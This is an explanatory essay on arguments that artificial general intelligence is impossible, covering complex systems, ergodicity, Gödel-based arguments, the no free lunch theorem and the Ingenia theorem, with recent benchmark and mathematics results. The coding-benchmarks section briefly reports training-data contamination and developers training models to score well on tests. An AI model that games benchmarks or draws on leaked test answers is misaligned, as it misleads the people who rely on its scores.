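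Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour equations can capture. USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a Swiss university's report on a seminar about the book, gives the motion of the planets and a combustion engine as examples of logic systems. These can be very complicated without being complex. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

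- Their parts change over time, and new kinds of part can appear.
- Different parts interact in different ways.
- Several physical forces act on them at once.
- They are non-ergodic, a term explained below.
- An outside source of energy keeps them from settling down.
- Their boundary with their surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can make a large difference later.

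Landgrebe and Smith think human intelligence has all seven features, but some of them are compatible with very accurate modelling. Simon points out that the equations for several bodies moving under gravity usually have no exact solution, yet NASA deflected an asteroid 160 metres wide from 7 million miles away.

The book calls a model adequate if engineers can use it to build something that meets a given set of requirements. Errors in the model don't matter if the requirements are still met. For example, a weather forecast can be adequate for deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow but not for choosing a dry day next month. By this definition, a model of intelligence is adequate for AGI if a machine running it can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a person, even if the model can't predict what any particular person will do.

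Landgrebe and Smith also give a short argument that no program can model a complex system adequately. A computer is a logic system, and they say that whatever it runs can only be a model of a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses how a model works with what it represents. He also cites the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. The rules are easy to program, but people still have to run the program to see what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only imitate some of the output of a complex system. But an AGI needs only the right output, whether or not the computer producing it is complex in their sense.

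### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if its average over time along one history equals its average over all possible histories. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will get an average of about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who each roll once. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, the condition is:

lim(*T*→∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average over an ever longer time *T*, and the right side is the average over all histories. In a non-ergodic process, the time average either never converges or can converge to a different value.

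Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, so a typical gambler loses about 5% per round.

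Someone who starts with $100 can expect the following:

| Rounds | Average over all gamblers | Gambler with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of gamblers have more than they started with. A few enormous fortunes pull up the average.

The gamble is non-ergodic, but it is easy to model. A program that had watched enough past rounds could estimate the two factors and their probabilities and warn people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack such regular patterns. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that these patterns are missing, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish.

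### Learning from past data

A machine learning program typically looks for a rule that makes few errors on its training examples. Its average error on *n* examples is:

(1/*n*) × Σ error(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the rule's answer to example *i*, and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer. Developers hope that a rule with a low average error on the training examples will also do well on new cases. The usual guarantees of this assume that the training examples and the new cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so new cases will always differ from the training data, and good results in training guarantee nothing about how the rule will do on them.

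Non-ergodicity and a change of distribution are different problems, though. Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins at random and flips it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The average share of heads over all histories is 50%, but no history settles on that share, so the process is non-ergodic. After ten flips, a learner will almost certainly know which coin it is and can predict well from then on. Solomonoff induction likewise learns to predict data from any computable distribution, whether or not the process is ergodic.

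The distribution can also change in a perfectly regular world. A camera system trained only on daytime pictures may fail at night, even though night follows day predictably. Such failures are a weakness of machine learning. But a system may still succeed on new data without a guarantee that it will. Someone who has learned to add small numbers can add larger ones, because the method is the same.

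The book applies the argument to language, claiming that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that ChatGPT arguably already responds appropriately, although he doubts that it understands what it writes. The number of possible conversations is huge, but there are also nearly 10¹⁰⁰ ways to pair two 50-digit numbers, and children learn to add such numbers from a tiny fraction of those pairs.

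### What the universal approximation theorem proves

One reply that Landgrebe and Smith consider is based on a theorem about neural networks. In a simple network, each unit in a middle layer multiplies the inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and these weights are also adjustable. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik's group published in 1989, is that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some such network stays within that margin of the function throughout the region.

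The reason is fairly easy to see for a function of one variable. If the fixed curve is S-shaped, subtracting one copy from another that rises slightly earlier leaves a bump. With enough narrow bumps of the right heights, a network can trace any continuous line. The fixed curve must not be a polynomial, because adding polynomials of a given degree only produces polynomials of that degree or lower.

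If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the theorem suggests that a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks can represent a great deal, but give three reasons why this does not make AGI possible. The first is that the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. This is correct, and it is enough to show that the theorem does not prove AGI possible.

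Their other reasons are weaker. They say that the theorem covers only a bounded range of inputs, whereas nature is open-ended. But a robot's inputs are always bounded, because its cameras and microphones have a limited range. They also doubt that there is a stable function to approximate, because human behaviour changes with the situation. But a function can allow for this if its input includes the recent past. For example, a chatbot whose input includes the earlier conversation may answer a repeated question differently the second time, as a person may.

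### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

The other reply is that a computer can simulate any finite physical process, including a working brain. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a strict version of this idea, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which requires the simulation to be perfect. He showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

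Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept that the mind is physical. They point out that the principle is a conjecture about physics and argue that modern physics does not support it. They add that a simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state. For a brain, this would mean measuring the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and describing the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information.

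This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. However, it concerns what people can measure and leaves open whether a simulation is mathematically possible. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call the obstacle "in-practice unobtainability". That is a weaker claim than the one in their book, and it does not cover machines that reach human-level ability without copying a brain.

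They also argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it could not forecast what would happen in an open environment. But a living person also follows one history and cannot forecast most of what will happen. If a simulated brain responded to events as the original would have, it would be just as intelligent.

### Known and possible mathematics

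Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks the book confuses two meanings of "cannot". One is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems. The other is that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second and compare their result to the halting problem, but they do not give a proof of that kind. Their evidence is that existing methods fail, and they often write of "existing" mathematics or "any known type" of model.

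They reply that a suitable method would require a greater breakthrough than the invention of calculus, and that leading scientists have ruled one out. Rapaport objects that this only appeals to authority, and that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined it either. He also rejects the book's comparison between AGI and a perpetual motion machine, because no known law rules out AGI in the way that known laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

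This objection defeats the claim of mathematical impossibility, because the argument cannot establish a formal limit without a proof that covers unknown methods. If building AGI required a model of the brain, the argument could still be a good reason to expect AGI to be very difficult.

### Whether a machine needs a perfect model

Rapaport thinks this argument does not rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI). He distinguishes emulation, doing something in the same way as a person, from simulation, getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order by following different steps. He adds that because people differ, there is no standard human brain to copy, so an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

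A good model usually leaves out most of what it describes. In Rapaport's example, a balloonist does not need to know the position of every atom of gas. Animals' senses also ignore most of what happens around them, and an animal that noticed everything would be overwhelmed. The book's standard for self-driving cars is the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport thinks a more sensible standard is whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. The book also cites missed puns as a failure of inadequate models of language, but people miss puns too, and Rapaport notes that a machine that missed them might still rule the world.

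Simon similarly argues that a program could have human-level intelligence without predicting what a particular person will choose, just as a computer can simulate a realistic hurricane without predicting exactly which houses a real one will hit. He compares such a program to a popular drum machine of the 1980s, which people used to make music even though it could not reproduce the fine timing of human drummers.

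Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection. They say that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence of a parrot that finds food in an unfamiliar situation on its first try. This is a fair answer to the charge of perfectionism, but it is again a claim about what people know now. Engineers can build a capable system without fully understanding the natural one, as they did with aircraft long before anyone fully understood birds.

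### Whether people escape the argument

People also learn from a limited past and live among complex systems. If these conditions prevent a computer from becoming intelligent, it is not obvious how people become intelligent despite them.

Simon argues that whether people can cope with complex systems depends on what coping means. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model, people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so travellers pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but computers can use rules of thumb too.

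Landgrebe and Smith answer that a human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. They think people have it because humans evolved as complex organisms, not because human brains run mathematical models. An organism can do something without having a model of it, as a bird does when it flies.

However, decades of experience and a very long evolution have prepared adults to deal with unfamiliar problems. The answer also does not explain why the ability is out of a machine's reach. If people respond to new situations better than chance, there must be some connection between the features of those situations and the responses that work, and a machine might learn to use it. Landgrebe and Smith could say that mathematics can't express this connection, but that is what they set out to prove.

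Evolution also produced human intelligence without a theory of how intelligence works, and training a neural network does not require one either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a machine cannot evolve as organisms do because its design fixes its possible states in advance. But a fixed set of states can be enormous, and they give no reason to think that none of them would support human-level intelligence.

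### Coding benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that AI is acquiring general abilities. Much of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith think benchmark scores mainly reflect AI systems' exposure to the questions and developers' efforts to raise the scores.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to fix each problem without seeing the tests that check its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

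Most of these flaws make models look worse than they are. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so working solutions failed. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

Contamination, where a model has seen test problems or answers during training, raises scores instead. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, its written reasoning included information from the software's release notes about an option that the hidden tests required. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right to distrust the scores, but the flawed tests do not show that the models were less capable than their scores suggested.

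The paper also cites SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. They don't mention that the best score on the public tasks later rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

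OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and stopped recommending the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones. Even if models had gone from failing every broken task to passing them all, that would explain only about 30 of the 57 percentage points. Contamination may explain some of the rest, although OpenAI found less of it than in SWE-bench Verified.

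Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible. Their claim covers every machine anyone could build, whereas the audits found faults in particular tests.

### New problems and real work

They make the testable prediction that models will fail on fresh, private tests because models cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training. They cite the puzzle tests in *The Illusion of Thinking* as early evidence.

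Recent results count against this argument. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many academic subjects, was 8% when it came out in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The scores are not exactly comparable because the newer model could use tools, and contamination of its training data could have raised its score.

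Contamination is a much less likely explanation when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. Anthropic reports that its new models solved two open problems in black hole physics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. MindStudio, a software company, notes that this score relied on an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and that the test's organisers do not regard such a score as proof of general intelligence.

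Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a new proof follows the familiar rules of mathematics, unlike most problems in everyday life. But the text of the proof was not in the training data. If familiar rules are enough to make a new problem solvable, their prediction can apply only to problems without such rules, and it is not clear that people can solve those either.

Tests based on ordinary work give their view more support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

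Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. This could explain why a model can do very well on an exam and still fall short at work.

However, the gap is shrinking. The best average in the Epoch tests rose from 65% in October 2026 to 82% a month later, with Fable 5.2. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete freelance projects, such as designing a building or editing a video, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% with Fable 5. Professionals still did better on most projects, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but their argument sets no level at which the improvement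 should stop.

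## Gödel's theorem and the claim that mathematicians surpass machines

Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion to the halting problem but have no proof of that kind. An older argument for human superiority starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no fixed set of axioms and rules can settle every question of arithmetic. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that mathematicians can go beyond any such set, and that their minds therefore cannot work like computers.

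### The incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and of rules for deriving theorems from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first theorem: any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem has three conditions:

- The system is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation. By the usual rules of logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, so it leaves nothing out.
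- A program can list the axioms. If every true statement of arithmetic were an axiom, the system would be complete, but no program could list its axioms.
- The system covers addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Euclidean geometry does not, and Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that it has a complete set of axioms.

In his proof, Gödel gave every formula a number, much as Turing later gave one to every machine. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number too. A program can then check by arithmetic whether one number encodes a proof of the formula that another number encodes.

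The next step is to make a sentence refer to itself. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, describes the standard method. Take a formula with a blank, such as "*x* is even", and fill the blank with the formula's own number. The result is the formula's diagonal. If "*x* is even" has the number 500, its diagonal is "500 is even". Now take the formula "the diagonal of formula *x* has no proof", and suppose its number is 7,000. (Real formula numbers are much larger.) Its diagonal is:

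"The diagonal of formula 7,000 has no proof."

This sentence is itself the diagonal of formula 7,000, so it is true exactly when it has no proof. Logicians call it the system's Gödel sentence, or G.

If the system proves G, it can verify that proof by arithmetic, so it also proves that G has a proof. This contradicts G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that the system cannot disprove G either. Barkley Rosser later removed the need for this stronger assumption by using a different sentence.

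This reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, G is true. The system can prove this conditional itself (Detlefsen 1998, *Gödel's theorems*). If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which is impossible. The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

A stronger system can often prove the consistency of a weaker one. In Koellner's example, a system called second-order arithmetic proves the consistency of ordinary arithmetic, third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on without end.

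### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961) argues in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that a machine has a finite number of parts and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce that system's Gödel sentence. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concludes that the person can do something the machine cannot, and that the same is true for any other machine.

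The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. AGI would still be possible, because very few cognitive tasks involve recognising a Gödel sentence. Lucas accepts that a machine could do better than people in nearly every other respect, and he calls the question it cannot answer "niggling". He only wants to show that minds and machines are different.

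Turing had already objected that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replies that he only has to outdo whichever machine someone proposes as a model of the mind.

The proposer could then add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, or program the machine to keep constructing Gödel sentences and adding them. Lucas answers that the altered machine has a new Gödel sentence. This is correct, but it does not show that a person can always take the next step. Constructing a Gödel sentence is mechanical, and one machine can do it for another. For example, second-order arithmetic proves the Gödel sentence of ordinary arithmetic, so a program that searches for proofs in the stronger system will eventually prove it.

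### Knowing that a system is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent. The machine can prove this too, and someone who does not know whether the system is consistent can conclude nothing more. Chalmers thinks Lucas's argument fails here, because a system that captured human reasoning might be as complex as the brain, and people have no general ability to see whether such a system is consistent.

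Even one extra axiom can make consistency hard to judge. Suppose someone adds Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, to the usual axioms of arithmetic. If the conjecture is false, a calculation with some even number will disprove it, so the new system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, the new system is consistent, provided the usual axioms are true. Anyone who could immediately see whether the new system is consistent would therefore know whether the conjecture is true.

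Lucas replies that people can reasonably assert their own consistency without a formal proof, because they reject contradictions when they find them and could not think otherwise. But rejecting the contradictions they find doesn't show that none remain. Lucas himself mentions that the common-sense theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent. A machine could also reject contradictions as it found them and become confident, on good evidence, that it was consistent. The second theorem only rules out a proof of consistency within the machine's own system. Krajewski (2020) concludes that people cannot prove their own consistency either.

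The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines, to which the theorem would not apply. Lucas answers that an inconsistent system proves everything, but people do not assert everything. He regards human contradictions as mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine.

This is a fair description of people, but a program could also accept statements provisionally and withdraw some of them when they led to a contradiction. Lucas thinks Gödel's method would still defeat such a program because it follows definite rules. However, the theorem is about systems that never withdraw a theorem. There may be no program that can list the statements a self-correcting program keeps for ever, in which case the second condition of the theorem fails.

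### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. Koellner explains that Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that either no finite machine can match the human mind in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could settle, or both. Gödel believed the first but did not think he could prove it. He allowed that some machine might produce exactly the theorems that people can prove. If so, nobody could know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was true.

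In *A Theorem about Computationalism and “Absolute” Truth*, Charlesworth (2016) points out that even this conclusion has a weakness, because Gödel assumed that any formal system equivalent to human reasoning is consistent.

Koellner tests the stronger claim by granting its supporters generous assumptions. He imagines an ideal mathematician who knows every logical truth, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. She draws every logical consequence of what she knows, and everything she knows is true. From these assumptions, and standard ones about arithmetic and truth, Koellner can prove that at least one of Gödel's two possibilities holds. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the same assumptions are not enough to prove that the mind surpasses every machine. Lucas would need a further assumption about the mind that Gödel's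 theorem does not provide.

### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose mathematicians use an algorithm to establish truths. Penrose thinks they understand what they are doing and do not blindly follow rules nobody could fathom, so they should be able to know the algorithm and see that it is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. But then they could also see that its Gödel sentence is true, even though the algorithm cannot establish it. Penrose (1996), replying to critics, concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm".

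So mathematicians might use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Chalmers points out that a program that simulated a brain would not look like a short list of axioms and rules. An equivalent list exists, but its rules could be about as complicated as the program itself. Mathematicians can check each line of a proof without understanding the processes in their brains that do the checking.

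Penrose accepts that such an algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. It would have to establish truths that cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, and he does not see how natural selection could have produced it, since our remote ancestors had no use for such truths. But they had no use for chess either, and computers play it better than people, who rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes.

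He also argues that engineers who produced a mathematical robot by training or simulated evolution would know the procedure they had used, even if the robot was too complicated to understand. This is true, but knowing the procedure does not show that everything the robot will assert is true. The developers of a language model know its training method and all its weights, but cannot guarantee that its answers are correct.

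*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a new argument that does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures every method of proof available to people. A mathematician can express this as "I am F".
2. Those methods are sound, so F is sound. Adding the assumption "I am F" gives a larger system, F′, which must also be sound.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
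4. But the mathematician has just derived that sentence from the assumption "I am F", and F′ should be able to do the same.
5. This is a contradiction, so the mathematician is not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers considers this a much better argument, but he objects to the second step, which requires mathematicians to be certain that they are sound. He shows that such certainty can lead to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a computer. An example is the sentence "Anna does not believe this sentence". If Anna believed it, she would believe something false. If she is certain that she never believes anything false, she can conclude that she does not believe it. This conclusion is the sentence itself, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself.

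Penrose replies that his argument only needs statements of the form "this computation never halts". Anna's sentence does not have this form, and a mind could consistently trust all its beliefs about statements that do.

This reply works if Anna is not a computer. If she is a program, whether she will ever assert a given sentence is a question about what a computation does. Someone who knows the program can rewrite her sentence in the form Penrose allows, which produces the contradiction again. A sound program therefore cannot have the certainty that the second step requires. Either people are not programs, or they are not entitled to be certain that they are sound. Penrose prefers the first explanation, but Gödel's theorem is compatible with both.

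### Ideal and real mathematicians

Penrose defends the certainty that mathematical reasoning is sound by saying that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he is concerned with what they can understand in principle. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse too. But science can rely on ordinary mathematics without assuming that every possible extension of human reasoning is sound. Chalmers accepts that people can see that everyday methods are sound, but he thinks Penrose's argument depends on much less familiar reasoning, in which someone repeats Gödel's step through ever longer infinite sequences of systems.

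Penrose admits that individual mathematicians, and even all of them together, may fall well short of the ideal mathematician. A machine could then match every real mathematician without matching the ideal one. He asks how people could approach an ideal beyond computation if they were computers themselves. But programs can make progress towards goals that no program can reach. For instance, a program can keep finding more programs that halt, although no program can decide whether any given program halts.

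In a related objection, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a person produces only a finite amount of speech and writing in a lifetime, so some program could reproduce all of it. Penrose replies that a table of answers to every possible question would be impossibly large, and that whoever wrote it would have to understand mathematics to get the answers right. This is a good argument against building AI that way, but it does not answer the narrower point that a machine could produce any finite collection of human proofs without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

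### A limit that people may share

Ganguly (2025) applies incompleteness to AI in *Dual Computational Horizons*, pointing out that no amount of computing power would let a consistent reasoning program prove every truth it can express. The same would be true of a person who reasoned by fixed rules, even with unlimited time and paper.

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) considers a language model that writes proofs for a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. He argues that there will always be statements the pair cannot settle, and that retraining the model only creates a new system that has such statements too. But he grants that the limit is "not unique to LLMs" and would also apply to human mathematicians if their reasoning is a finite system of the same kind.

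Buono's proof is unreliable because it assumes that a program can always determine whether a statement is derivable, which no program can do for a consistent system with enough arithmetic. But Gödel's theorem is enough for the main point. However the model is trained, the pair can only certify statements that follow from the checker's axioms. A mathematician who submits proofs to the same checker has the same limit. Either could go further by adopting a new axiom, but the axiom would need justification in both cases.

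### What machines have proved

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is equivalent to the claim that a particular program never halts, so it is the kind of statement Penrose's argument is about.

*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles this decades-old problem. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, maps some smaller part of the space into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. The paper constructs a transformation that does not. An internal Anthropic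 model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

There are other cases like these. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

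These results are strong evidence against Penrose's expectation that computation alone could not produce a machine capable of intelligent mathematics. He could reply that the machines find proofs without understanding them, but then their lack of understanding would not prevent them from outperforming mathematicians.

The results do not refute Gödel's theorem or any claim about what a fixed system can never prove. The formal proof about Hilbert space follows from the checker's axioms, so incompleteness did not stand in the way of finding it. If the checker is consistent, its Gödel sentence cannot be proved from those axioms, no matter how many other problems machines solve. Lucas claimed that a person could always recognise such a sentence as true, even for a system as complex as a human brain. That claim is untested because nobody has had a system that complex to examine.

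## Proofs that human-level ability cannot be learned from data

Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can prove from fixed axioms, but theorems that limit what a machine can learn from examples matter more for current AI, because developers train it on data instead of writing out its rules. The best known is the "no free lunch" theorem. A newer one, the Ingenia theorem, has led some cognitive scientists to conclude that nobody can train a human-like machine in a realistic amount of time.

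### The no free lunch theorem

Suppose a learner has to label three objects, A, B and C, with a 0 or a 1. There are eight possible labellings. The learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. Two labellings always fit what it has seen, and they disagree about C:

| Labels of A and B | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 and 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010 and 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100 and 101 |
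| 1, 1 | 110 and 111 |

If all eight labellings are equally likely, every prediction has a 50% chance of being right. A learner that always copies A's label is right on four of the eight labellings, and so is one that always predicts the opposite. More examples do not help, because even when 999 of 1,000 labels are known, two labellings still fit.

The general theorem is that all learners do equally well on unseen examples, on average over all possible labellings. Brcic and Yampolskiy list it as proved, along with a similar theorem about optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Their table also lists proven exceptions, such as in coevolution, where competing solutions improve by playing against one another.

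The tie disappears if some labellings are more likely than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each have a probability of 35%, and the other six have 5% each. The learner that copies A's label is now right 80% of the time, and the one that predicts the opposite is right 20% of the time. (Bennett's proof about weak policies also treats all tasks as equally likely.)

### Inductive bias

Copying A's label is a crude example of an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) gives the more useful example of convolutional neural networks, which learn to recognise images.

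A network layer that connects every pixel of a 100-by-100 grey image to every point of an equally large output needs 100 million adjustable weights. A convolutional layer can apply the same nine weights to every three-by-three patch of the image. This builds in the assumption that an edge or a corner looks the same wherever it appears, which is true of photographs, so the network needs far fewer examples. It would be a poor assumption for a table of unrelated numbers.

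The no free lunch theorem applies to people too. They can learn only because the world has regularities that suit their inductive biases, and a machine needs only a bias that suits those same regularities. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find a good inductive bias for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is computation. On that assumption, a human-like program exists in principle, and the problem is to find it.

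In the thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Ingenia has error-free records of what people do in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each record pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, both written as strings of bits.

The "AI-by-Learning" problem is to use these records to find a program *A*, no longer than *K* bits, that satisfies this condition:

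Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might display in situation *s*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *n* is the maximum length of a situation in bits. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a random behaviour is human-like. The program has to beat that chance by a margin of ε(*n*), which may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

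This is a very low standard. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1/*n*². The program then has to behave like a person in 1.01% of situations, compared with 1% if it chose behaviours at random. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the probability of success doesn't shrink too quickly either.

The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They think the same is true of systems with only one major human ability, such as language or reasoning. Building a mind in pieces would not help either, since a fast way to build and combine the pieces would also be a fast way to build the whole.

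### How the proof works

The proof starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A program receives random examples of *n*-bit questions with one-bit answers, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some fast program of at most *k* bits answers every question correctly.
2. No program of at most *k* bits beats chance by more than a negligible amount.

The task is to determine which case holds. The negligible amount shrinks much faster than the margin in AI-by-Learning, and could be about 10⁻³⁰ for questions 10,000 bits long.

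The two cases are very different but hard to tell apart, because a perfect program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, which had been an open question for decades. A fast method for learning them would therefore also give a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including the switch puzzle. Van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from Hirahara's work.

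They then show how a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise, answer "case 2".

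In case 2, no program within the size limit clearly beats chance, so M cannot find one. In case 1, such a program exists, so repeated runs of M will almost certainly find one. If each run has a 1% chance of success, for example, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

### Whether the proof is about human behaviour

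Guerzhoy finds the error in the second step. M only has to learn from records of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can sample. M might work well on human behaviour but fail on other distributions, and so not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

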